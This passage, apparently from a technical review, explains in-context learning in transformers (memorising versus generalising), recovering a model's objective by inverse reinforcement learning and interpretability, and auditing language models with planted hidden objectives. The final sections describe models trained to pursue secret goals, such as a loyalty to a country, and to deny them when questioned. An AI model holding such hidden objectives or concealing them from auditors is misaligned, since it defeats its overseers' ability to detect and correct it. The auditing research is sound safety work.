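*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

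The rows of *X* are the example inputs, *y* is now the list of their outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples and shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

In an invented case with *D* = 1, *w* is a slope, and the ridge estimate is Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *σ*²). Here *σ*² is 0.25, and training contains only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1. The model has to predict *y* at *x* = 3.

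| Task | Examples (*x*, *y*) | Right answer, without noise | Memorising predictor | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training, slope 1 | (1, 1.5), (2, 1.5) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| New, slope 2 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

On the new task, a slope of 1 fits the examples badly, but a slope of −1 fits them far worse, so the memorising predictor puts nearly all its weight on 1. More examples from the new task would only increase that weight. On the training task, the memorising predictor does better than ridge regression, because noise has made the slope look shallower and ridge regression doesn't use the fact that only two slopes occurred in training.

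### Reading a model's errors

This classification is an inference from the definitions of mismatch, malfunction, capability failure and adaptive plasticity, and none of the regression studies uses it.

| Model's answers on training tasks | Model's answers on new tasks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the memorising predictor | Close to the memorising predictor, and wrong | Mismatch |
| Far from both predictors | Far from both predictors | Malfunction |
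| Close to the best predictor | Far from both predictors | Capability failure in the new setting |
| Close to ridge | Close to ridge | Adaptive plasticity |

Even the best predictor makes chance errors. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's average squared error into its gap from the best predictor and the posterior variance, which is the same for every model and shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In the invented example, the posterior variance for ridge regression is 0.43, so a typical error on new tasks is about 0.65, and an error of that size does not indicate a malfunction.

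A model that behaves like ridge regression, as in the last row of the table, does slightly worse on its training tasks than it could have. Measured only against the training optimum, it has a small malfunction, but the behavior that causes this shortfall also lets it cope with new tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure its distance from both the training optimum and ridge regression.

### Transformers and linear functions

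In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of experiment for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, only on noiseless regression problems with 20 coefficients. Without noise, the best predictor is ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with *σ*² set to zero.

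Errors here are scaled so that always answering zero would score 1. Least squares has no error once a prompt contains 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Training had included about 32 million sets of coefficients, but picking the best of those for each test would have given an error of around 0.2, so the transformer had evidently learned a method and was not looking up coefficients from training.

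Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts. Least squares would still have made no error in any row of this table.

| Change to a prompt with 40 examples | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Each coordinate has the same sign in every example, but not in the question | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

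The rule that was best in training would have worked perfectly on the rescaled inputs, so the transformer's failures there are not a mismatch. It had learned to approximate that rule only over the range of inputs it trained on. In 20 dimensions, inputs three times the usual length almost never occur by chance, so training put no pressure on how the model handled them, just as selection does little to shape a reaction norm in conditions a population rarely meets.

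With noisy examples, by contrast, the transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, except when there were about 20 examples. Least squares is not the best method for noisy data, because it fits the noise as well. This is mismatch, because the model kept to the method that was best for its training data after that method had stopped being the best.

Even in this case, the training optimum is undefined for a prompt with 30 noisy examples. No linear function passes exactly through them all, so such a prompt had zero probability in noiseless training. Least squares is the natural way to extend the optimum to these prompts, but other extensions would have done equally well in training.

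### How many training tasks it takes

In the main experiment by Garg and colleagues, the transformer was trained on new coefficients in every prompt, so its training optimum already applied to new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number of training tasks, which makes the two predictors give different predictions. They used 8 coefficients, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25, and varied the number of tasks while keeping the total amount of training the same.

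With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, doing nearly as well as possible on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor would have.

To find where the switch occurs, they gave the models more data without adding tasks. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra data brought a model closer to the memorising predictor, as expected. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra data brought the model closer to ridge regression, although the memorising predictor would still have had a lower training loss.

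The threshold varied with the model, its training and the task. In a smaller transformer it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalising large weights during training lowered it. It roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. This rise is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

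Raventós and colleagues tested whether the models above the threshold were undertrained and would eventually have memorised their tasks. They trained small transformers four times as long, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not change. They concluded that models above and below it learn in different ways.

### A stage on the way to memorising

Later work has mostly gone against that conclusion. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In all three, models with an intermediate number of training tasks first behaved like the general predictor and later like the memorising one.

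They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. After *N* steps of training, the log-odds that a model favours the memorising predictor are

*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*C*

Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and Δ*C* is the penalty for its greater complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. The penalty dominates early on, and the gain in accuracy overtakes it at

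*N** = (Δ*C* / *γ*Δ*L*)^(1/(1−*α*))

If *α* is 0.5, doubling the ratio of Δ*C* to Δ*L* means the switch takes four times as much training. More tasks raise Δ*C*, because there is more to store, and lower Δ*L*, because the two predictors become more alike. With enough tasks, the switch may lie beyond any practical amount of training, which would look like the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found.

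Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs very well (an average *R*² of 0.97 in regression) by fitting three numbers to each set of 11 training runs. The weakest part is the measure of complexity, which gave poor results in three of the classification settings until they multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five. They also fitted outputs only on training tasks, whereas the harm from a mismatch appears on new tasks.

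Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the earlier threshold. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their transformers were still getting closer to the general predictor late in training, but were approaching the memorising one faster. This shows that memorising continues above the apparent threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues extrapolate that these models would eventually get worse at new tasks, but they don't show that this had begun.

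Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical reason why generalising comes before memorising. They break the memorising predictor into a series of increasingly complicated terms. The first few depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks, and together approximate ridge regression. Later terms depend on finer details that identify the exact tasks in the training set. Simple learning systems learn the terms in order, so they generalise first, and in this account generalising is a form of underfitting.

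The approximation improves with longer prompts. When the training tasks average zero, the early terms recover on average a share *L* / (*L* + *D* + 1) of the true coefficients, where *L* is the number of examples and *D* the number of coefficients. That is 64 per cent for 16 examples and 8 coefficients, and 96 per cent for 96 examples and 3 coefficients. In the second case, a simple network trained on four carefully chosen tasks solved new tasks almost perfectly and still hadn't memorised the four after a billion training prompts.

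Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, always with 256 tasks. They gave every set of tasks the same average and spread, but varied how far its finer statistics departed from a normal distribution. All the models first approached ridge regression. Models trained on an ordinary random set of tasks then began to memorise. Models trained on sets with a smaller departure did so later, and those trained on sets with the main departure removed kept generalising until training ended. The number of tasks therefore matters mainly because a large random sample looks more like the distribution it came from.

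The same sequence occurs in a different task. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, generated documents from *D* topics, each with its own frequencies for *K* words. For a new topic, the best forecast after *t* words gives each word a probability of (*c* + 1) / (*t* + *K*) of coming next, where *c* is the number of times it has already appeared. For the training topics, the best forecast comes from inferring the document's topic and using the stored frequencies for that topic.

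The amount of data a model needs to learn the counting rule depends on the number of distinct words, *K*, but not on the number of topics, *D*. The model starts to specialise in the training topics at around *DK* / *T* documents, where *T* is the length of a document. With 512 topics, 32 distinct words and documents of 128 words, that is 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents at which specialisation starts, but doesn't change the amount of data needed to learn the counting rule, so the model handles new topics well for longer. One-layer transformers followed both predictions without any fitted numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that models inevitably lose the general skill as their training data grow, unless something such as a limit on size or training time prevents it.

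A model may also be unable to memorise its training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four predictors for sequences of symbols. As the number of training tasks grows, a general rule that uses the order of the symbols starts to predict better than a memorising rule that ignores it, even on training sequences. A model that can't reach the full optimum may then generalise because that gives the best training performance it can achieve.

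A developer who tracks only training loss can easily miss that a model is losing its general skill. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 tasks steadily improves on its training data while its error on new tasks rises. With 100 tasks, both errors fall. Training loss improves in both cases, but the 10-task model is moving from adaptive plasticity to mismatch, and an earlier checkpoint would serve new users better.

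### When the prompt is unreliable

A model may also ignore its prompt because the prompt was a poor guide in training. Biologists expect plasticity to evolve where conditions change often and cues are reliable, and Ku and colleagues tested whether the same holds for transformers. In one task, models labelled images of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each prompt included a labelled example of the same character, but that label could be wrong, and the true labels could change during training. A model could copy the label in the prompt or rely on one stored in its weights.

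To test whether a model followed its prompt or relied on its weights, the researchers wrote prompts whose labels contradicted the current true labels. Models followed the prompt if the true labels had changed often during training and the training prompts had been accurate. They relied on their weights if the labels had stayed the same and the training prompts had often been wrong. The results were similar when models had to continue a wave.

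One result did not match biologists' expectation that selection will remove plasticity that has become unnecessary. With perfectly accurate prompts, models kept copying from the prompt even when the true labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping this skill has almost no downside for a transformer, or that 1,623 labels are hard to memorise. The second idea has some support from a separate test with nearly stable labels and mostly accurate prompts. There, models with only 100 characters to learn began by relying on their weights and later switched to the prompt.

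A model that ignores good examples in its prompt isn't necessarily defective. Suppose that in training the prompt's label was right 70 per cent of the time and the stored label was always right, so the best policy was to ignore the prompt. If someone then reassigns the labels at random, a model that keeps ignoring the prompt is right half the time, while copying the prompt would be right 70 per cent of the time. This loss of accuracy is a mismatch, and it would disappear if the old labels were restored.

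### Large language models

Nobody can calculate the memorising predictor for a large language model, because that would require a list of the tasks in its training text and their frequencies. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide such text into tasks. Later training stages add further tasks and rewards. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on training tasks as applying to narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

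The general idea does carry over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in-context learning works efficiently on familiar kinds of tasks but inherits the assumptions in the training mixture. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian description to large language models. But we can't determine the optimum for a model's training data from a good description of how the model responds to evidence, so we can't use that description to tell whether the model has reached the optimum.

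It is also uncertain when specialisation begins in large language models. In the topic experiments, it begins when the number of words in the training data exceeds the number of quantities needed to describe their source. Nobody knows the second number for human writing, so a large language model might be far from the point where it starts to lose general skills, or past it for some narrow kinds of task that were repeated many times in its training.

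Developers could partly restore the benchmark by mixing an artificial family of tasks into the training data. Because they would know every task in the family, they could calculate both predictors for it. This would show how the model handles new tasks of one simple kind at each checkpoint, but not how it handles requests for medical advice.

For ordinary tasks, testers can still use contradictory prompts. They might give a model several film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then ask it to label another. If the model keeps to the usual meanings, it may be unable to learn the swapped rule, or it may be following a good policy for its training text, where swapped labels are usually mistakes. Telling the model that the swap is deliberate would help distinguish these explanations. If it then labels the review as the examples do, it was already able to learn the swapped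 rule.

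## Recovering a model's objective from behaviour and internals

Testers usually have to guess what goal a model might have before they can test for it. Langosco and colleagues could rule out the end wall as their video-game agent's goal only because they had thought of testing it. In objective recovery, researchers instead start from a model's choices, or from the computation that produces them, and infer a goal that would explain the choices. Comparing that goal with the training reward helps to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill.

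### Working back from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which a given behaviour would be a good choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) proposes using the inverse method to teach machines by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

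The observer knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take, and how each action changes the state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor *γ* per step. Only the reward, *R*, is unknown. Because real agents make mistakes, observers often assume a noisily rational chooser, which takes better actions more often but not always:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp[*βA*(*s*, *a*)] / Σ exp[*βA*(*s*, *a*′)]

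The sum covers every action *a*′ available in state *s*. The advantage of action *a*, *A*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it minus the total it could expect after taking the best action. It is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. *β* measures the agent's competence. An agent with a *β* of 0 acts at random, and one with a very large *β* almost always takes the best action.

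Suppose an agent reaches a fork ten times. The left path leads to a coin, the right path leads to a wall, and the game ends either way. The agent goes right nine times. An observer who assumes that *β* is 2 compares two rewards. If the wall is worth 1 and the coin 0, the chance of going right is *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 88 per cent. If the coin is worth 1 and the wall 0, it is 12 per cent. Nine right turns and one left turn are therefore *e*¹⁶, or about 9 million, times as probable under the first reward.

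That inference depends on the value of *β*. If *β* were −2, the agent would usually take the worse action, so an agent that wanted the coin would go right 88 per cent of the time. Doubling the rewards and halving *β* leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. The ten choices therefore provide evidence only about *β* multiplied by the difference between the two rewards.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

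Fixing *β* doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, so that an observer couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited data and the right model of how the agent chooses.

One way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping, which pays the agent for entering a state and charges it for leaving. Each state gets a value *Φ*, and the new reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

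*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

Suppose the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, and *Φ* is 10 at a halfway mark and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the mark adds 9 to the reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the moment of arrival, so the two cancel. Staying forever subtracts 1 per step, which also totals 9 after discounting. An observer could therefore fit an agent's behaviour perfectly with a reward that includes a large bonus for reaching the halfway mark, even if the agent only passes through on its way to something else.

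A second kind of ambiguity matters more for mismatch. When an action has several possible outcomes, the agent's behaviour depends only on the average reward across them. Suppose a lever releases a coin or a gem with equal probability. An agent that values coins at 10 and gems at 0 will pull it as often as one with those values reversed, so we can't tell them apart however long we watch. If the lever later releases only coins, the first agent should pull it eagerly and the second should lose interest.

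Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as in the lever example. Wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, behaviour in the old one puts essentially no limit on what the recovered reward could be there. A reward that fits E1 perfectly may therefore be useless for predicting behaviour in E2.

Watching the agent in more than one environment reduces the ambiguity. If a second lever releases coins 80 per cent of the time, the observer can tell which agent is which by comparing how often each pulls the two levers. Testers use the same method when they move a coin away from the end of a level.

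### A goal and a degree of competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward could produce that behaviour with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always acts as the agent was seen to act. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity.

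The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward and planner. They show that the simplest pairs, or those very close to the simplest, include some absurd ones:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that ignores it
- a reward for doing exactly what the agent does, with a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each step
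- a penalty for doing exactly what the agent does, with a planner that takes the least rewarding action

Any sensible pair of goal and planner also has a mirror image, in which both are reversed. The mirror image behaves identically and is about as simple. The agent at the fork with a *β* of −2 is an example.

One objection is that the same reasoning would make physics impossible. A physicist could describe the universe by listing everything that ever happens as its initial condition, with laws that do nothing, and this description would be almost as short as the best one. The absurd pairs are a problem for simplicity only if the sensible pair is longer than they are. It might not be, because each absurd pair contains a complete description of the agent's behaviour, and the shortest way to generate that behaviour might be through a real goal and a real planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue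 that it isn't, partly because human biases are so complicated, but they present this step as a conjecture, and a complicated pair can still be the shortest explanation of complicated behaviour. The objection doesn't apply to the mirror images, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program.

How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the goal. A mirror image makes the same predictions in every situation, so it is harmless if the observer only wants to predict the agent. It would be disastrous for someone building a machine to satisfy a person's preferences, the case Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. Diagnosing a model also requires the right division, because developers want to repair one part and leave the other alone.

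### The agent that runs past the coin

Different combinations of goal and competence could explain why the coin agent runs past a coin. Its goal may be to reach the right-hand wall. Or its goal may be to get the coin, but it can't recognise one and heads for the far right, where the coin always was in training.

| Explanation | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
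| Wants the wall | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Wants to go right | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Keeps going |
| Wants the coin but can't recognise it | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Keeps going |

The agent kept going when it could pass through the wall, so reaching the wall probably wasn't its objective. But an agent searching blindly for a coin would have kept going too.

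Inverse reinforcement learning would normally reject the third explanation by assumption, without evidence against it. For example, Langosco and colleagues calculate how well a goal explains an agent's path by assuming that the agent is fairly good at pursuing whatever goal it has. Under that assumption, an agent that runs straight past a coin seems very unlikely to want it.

Researchers need an assumption or an experiment about the agent's competence to tell the explanations apart. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include judgements about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One possible source is evolutionary history, since a bias that looks irrational today might have been the best use of limited thinking in an "ancestral" range of environments. This idea is close to mismatch. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could work this out in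 practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The same objection applies to models, because assuming that a model's goal is its training reward rules out goal misgeneralization from the start.

The coin agent's network may not detect the coin, even if it can detect enemies and obstacles. Running right was enough to earn the reward, so training never required the network to detect the coin.

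Researchers could check whether the network registers coins by training a small classifier to predict from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) whether a coin is on the screen. If the classifier fails, the network probably doesn't register coins. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it.

A better experiment would improve the agent's recognition of coins without rewarding it for collecting them. Researchers could train the network to report whether a coin is visible, then put it back in the game. An agent that wanted coins should start to collect them, while one that wants to go right should keep going right. If its behaviour didn't change, the result would be ambiguous, because the network might have learned to report coins using parts that don't affect its choice of moves. But if no improvement in recognition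 ever changed where the agent went, the claim that it wants the coin would no longer predict anything.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Developers often keep a copy of a language model from before reward training, so researchers can collect replies from the earlier and later copies and look for a reward that favours the later copy's replies. They usually test this method on models they have trained themselves with a known reward, so that they can check the inferred reward against it.

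In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to produce less toxic text, then fitted a reward that had to score harmless text above toxic text by a margin. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84.2 per cent correctly for the model with 70 million parameters and 88.5 per cent for the one with 410 million.

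These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The main experiment appears to have used labelled sentences from a public dataset in place of text the models wrote before and after training. The paper describes this as learning from perfect demonstrations, but it comes close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier. Reward training also lowered the larger model's toxicity rate on a standard set of prompts only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, while the smaller model's fell from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent. If the method inferred the reward from this change in behaviour, it should have been less accurate for the larger model, but it was more accurate. The accuracy may therefore depend mostly on how well each network's internal features separate toxic sentences from harmless ones.

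Joselowitz and colleagues also saw the ambiguity directly. They fitted the reward in 60 passes through the data and examined the version after each pass. Eight versions for the smaller model classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Because the language model had been trained on only one reward, this variety leaves an auditor uncertain which version is right. The researchers nevertheless see the variety as a strength, because it may reflect the range of human preferences.

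Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure that uncertainty. They scored each reply as a sum of its features, weighted by *θ*, and first assumed that no feature mattered more than any other. Each pair of replies then made some weights more plausible and others less. This gave a range of plausible rewards, which they narrowed over five rounds of data.

Their most useful result came when they trained a fresh model on the average reward from the first round, when the range was still wide. The model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive text that wandered off topic or broke off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward, and the text remained fluent. The first-round reward had fitted the observed replies reasonably well, but training pushed the new model towards replies unlike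 any of them, where the reward was wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe this problem in theory.

The uncertainty measurements are harder to interpret. Fitting the data in five rounds produced a far narrower range than fitting it in one, with similar accuracy. In exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same evidence into rounds doesn't change the conclusion, so the narrowing must come either from extra data or from the method's approximations. Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and a reply's distance from the training data. But when a reward is a weighted sum of features, its uncertainty grows as the features move away from their average, whatever model is being audited. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the model's real goal, though auditors can still use the method to flag unfamiliar replies.

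In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama-2-7B and five known rewards. They gave a second network five replies to the same prompt, four from the model before reward training and one from after, and trained it to pick out the later one. The scores this network learns to assign are the recovered reward. On pairs of replies, the recovered reward agreed with the known one between 83.8 and 87.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent in all three studies, but the studies measured different things, so the figures in the table don't show a trend.

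| Study | What the recovered reward had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Separate toxic sentences from harmless ones | 84.2% and 88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues | Prefer the more helpful model's reply to the earlier model's | 72.5% and 72.9% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Agree with the known reward about which reply is better | 83.8% to 87.8% |

The mathematics behind the third method shows what kind of goal it can find. Apart from a constant for each prompt,

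recovered reward = *k* log(probability of the reply after training / probability before)

where *k* is a positive number that depends on how strongly training held the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model gave a certain evasive answer 90 per cent of the time before reward training and still does so afterwards. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the answer contributes nothing to the recovered reward, although the model gives it nearly every time. The method can detect what one stage of training changed, but it misses dispositions that an earlier stage had already produced.

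The formula also resembles the absurd reward for doing exactly what the agent does. It describes a change in behaviour, and it reveals a goal only if it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues tested the reward by training a new model on it. When GPT-4 compared replies from the new model and the original, it chose the new model's between 45.8 and 49.2 per cent of the time, which is close to an even split. But another method, which trains directly on the paired replies and produces no separate reward, reached 49.6 per cent. Reproducing a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a recovered reward is the right one.

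To find out what the recovered reward responded to, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a model that tended to pad its answers, they found 22 features that were unusually active in padded replies, including features for restating a point and adding needless caveats. In a model that refused too much, penalising the equivalent features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. This experimental result supports the claim that these features were connected with the unwanted refusals.

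To find the features, however, the researchers needed a set of replies already labelled as bad, usually between 100 and 500. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't supply such a set. The features also belong to the network that the researchers trained to recognise the model's replies, not to the language model itself.

### A representation of the cheese

Studying the computation inside a model, the counterpart of a biological mechanism, can help when behaviour alone is not enough. If the coin agent had internal signals that tracked the coin, and changing those signals changed where the agent went, then it could recognise coins after all.

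In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent of the kind that tends to keep going to the top right corner when the cheese moves. They found channels in the network that track the location of the cheese. A channel is a grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the input image, so a strong value in one part of the grid can mark something in the corresponding part of the maze.

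A channel that tracks the cheese might still have no influence on the agent's moves. To test this, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, where the cheese was somewhere else. These activations have an advantage over made-up numbers because the network produces such values in normal use. But the combination is artificial, since the rest of the network is still processing the first maze.

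Editing these channels steered the agent only partly. When the replacement activations came from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training. This suggests that at least two things influence the agent's choices: where the cheese appears to be, and a tendency to head for the old location.

An invented example shows why one goal may not be enough to describe such an agent. Suppose that, at a fork, the pull towards the cheese has a strength of 2 and the pull towards the corner has a strength of 1. Under the formula for a noisily rational chooser, with a *β* of 1, the agent takes the path to the cheese 73 per cent of the time. If researchers delete the cheese signal, the figure falls to 27 per cent. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the agent's goal is the cheese and that it sometimes slips,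 while someone who saw only the second might conclude that its goal is the corner. The agent had both pulls before the edit, which removed only the pull towards the cheese.

The maze results are good evidence that the network detects the cheese and uses that information to choose its moves. They count against the explanation that the agent ignores the cheese because it can't recognise it. They don't show that cheese is the agent's only or strongest goal, or how the agent will weigh the cheese against the corner in a very different maze. They also can't show which parts of training made the agent seek either one. To find that out, researchers would need checkpoints or agents with different training histories.

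Even deciding whether an internal signal represents a goal can be difficult. The cheese channels might represent a belief about where the cheese is, which another part of the network turns into movement. Complete access to the network's weights doesn't settle this, because the weights aren't labelled with what they represent. Editing the channels can help. If an edit changed both the agent's destination and how it steered around walls, the channels would be part of its general map of the maze. If it changed only the destination, it would be more reasonable to call them part of a goal.

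The coin agent shows that signals that look even more like a goal can also mislead. Its network had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

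Failing to find a goal is weak evidence that none exists, because the network may spread it across many components or encode it in a form that the researchers' tools don't detect. Positive results need controls. If an equally large edit to other channels sends the agent off course just as often, the original edit may only have disrupted the network.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers don't know the true goal of an ordinary language model, so they can't easily tell whether a method for finding it works. One solution is to plant a goal and see whether someone else can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, then asked several teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Most of the teams found it, using the model's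 behaviour, internals and training data.

This test is demanding because the objective was more general than any one habit. To find it, a team has to explain what several odd habits, such as adding needless details to answers, have in common. Ideally, the team would also predict a new habit. Success shows that skilled people can sometimes recover a planted objective, but one model isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed with others.

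Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to the behaviour when asked about it directly. An AI investigator then examines each model with a set of tools, which researchers can vary to see which ones help.

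The most effective tools used other models to generate many different prompts for the model under investigation. This favours broad behavioural testing, at least for behaviours like these. Internals may still be useful, because the tests include only planted behaviours that show up in some replies, which is how researchers confirm that they planted them. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations could be much harder to find by asking questions.

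Models that had learned a planted behaviour from invented documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. So we can't infer from an investigator's success rate on the benchmark how likely the investigator is to find a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training, because such a goal may leave different traces.

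Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours rather than goals, and an investigator can identify a behaviour without explaining it. For example, a model might defer to users because it aims to please them, because it has copied deferential replies, or because it doubts its own answers. To tell these apart, auditors could test the model when deferring would displease the user, such as when the user asks for blunt criticism, and separately measure its confidence in its answer. They would also need to audit some models with nothing planted in them, because an investigator that always reports a hidden objective would be right about every model that has one.
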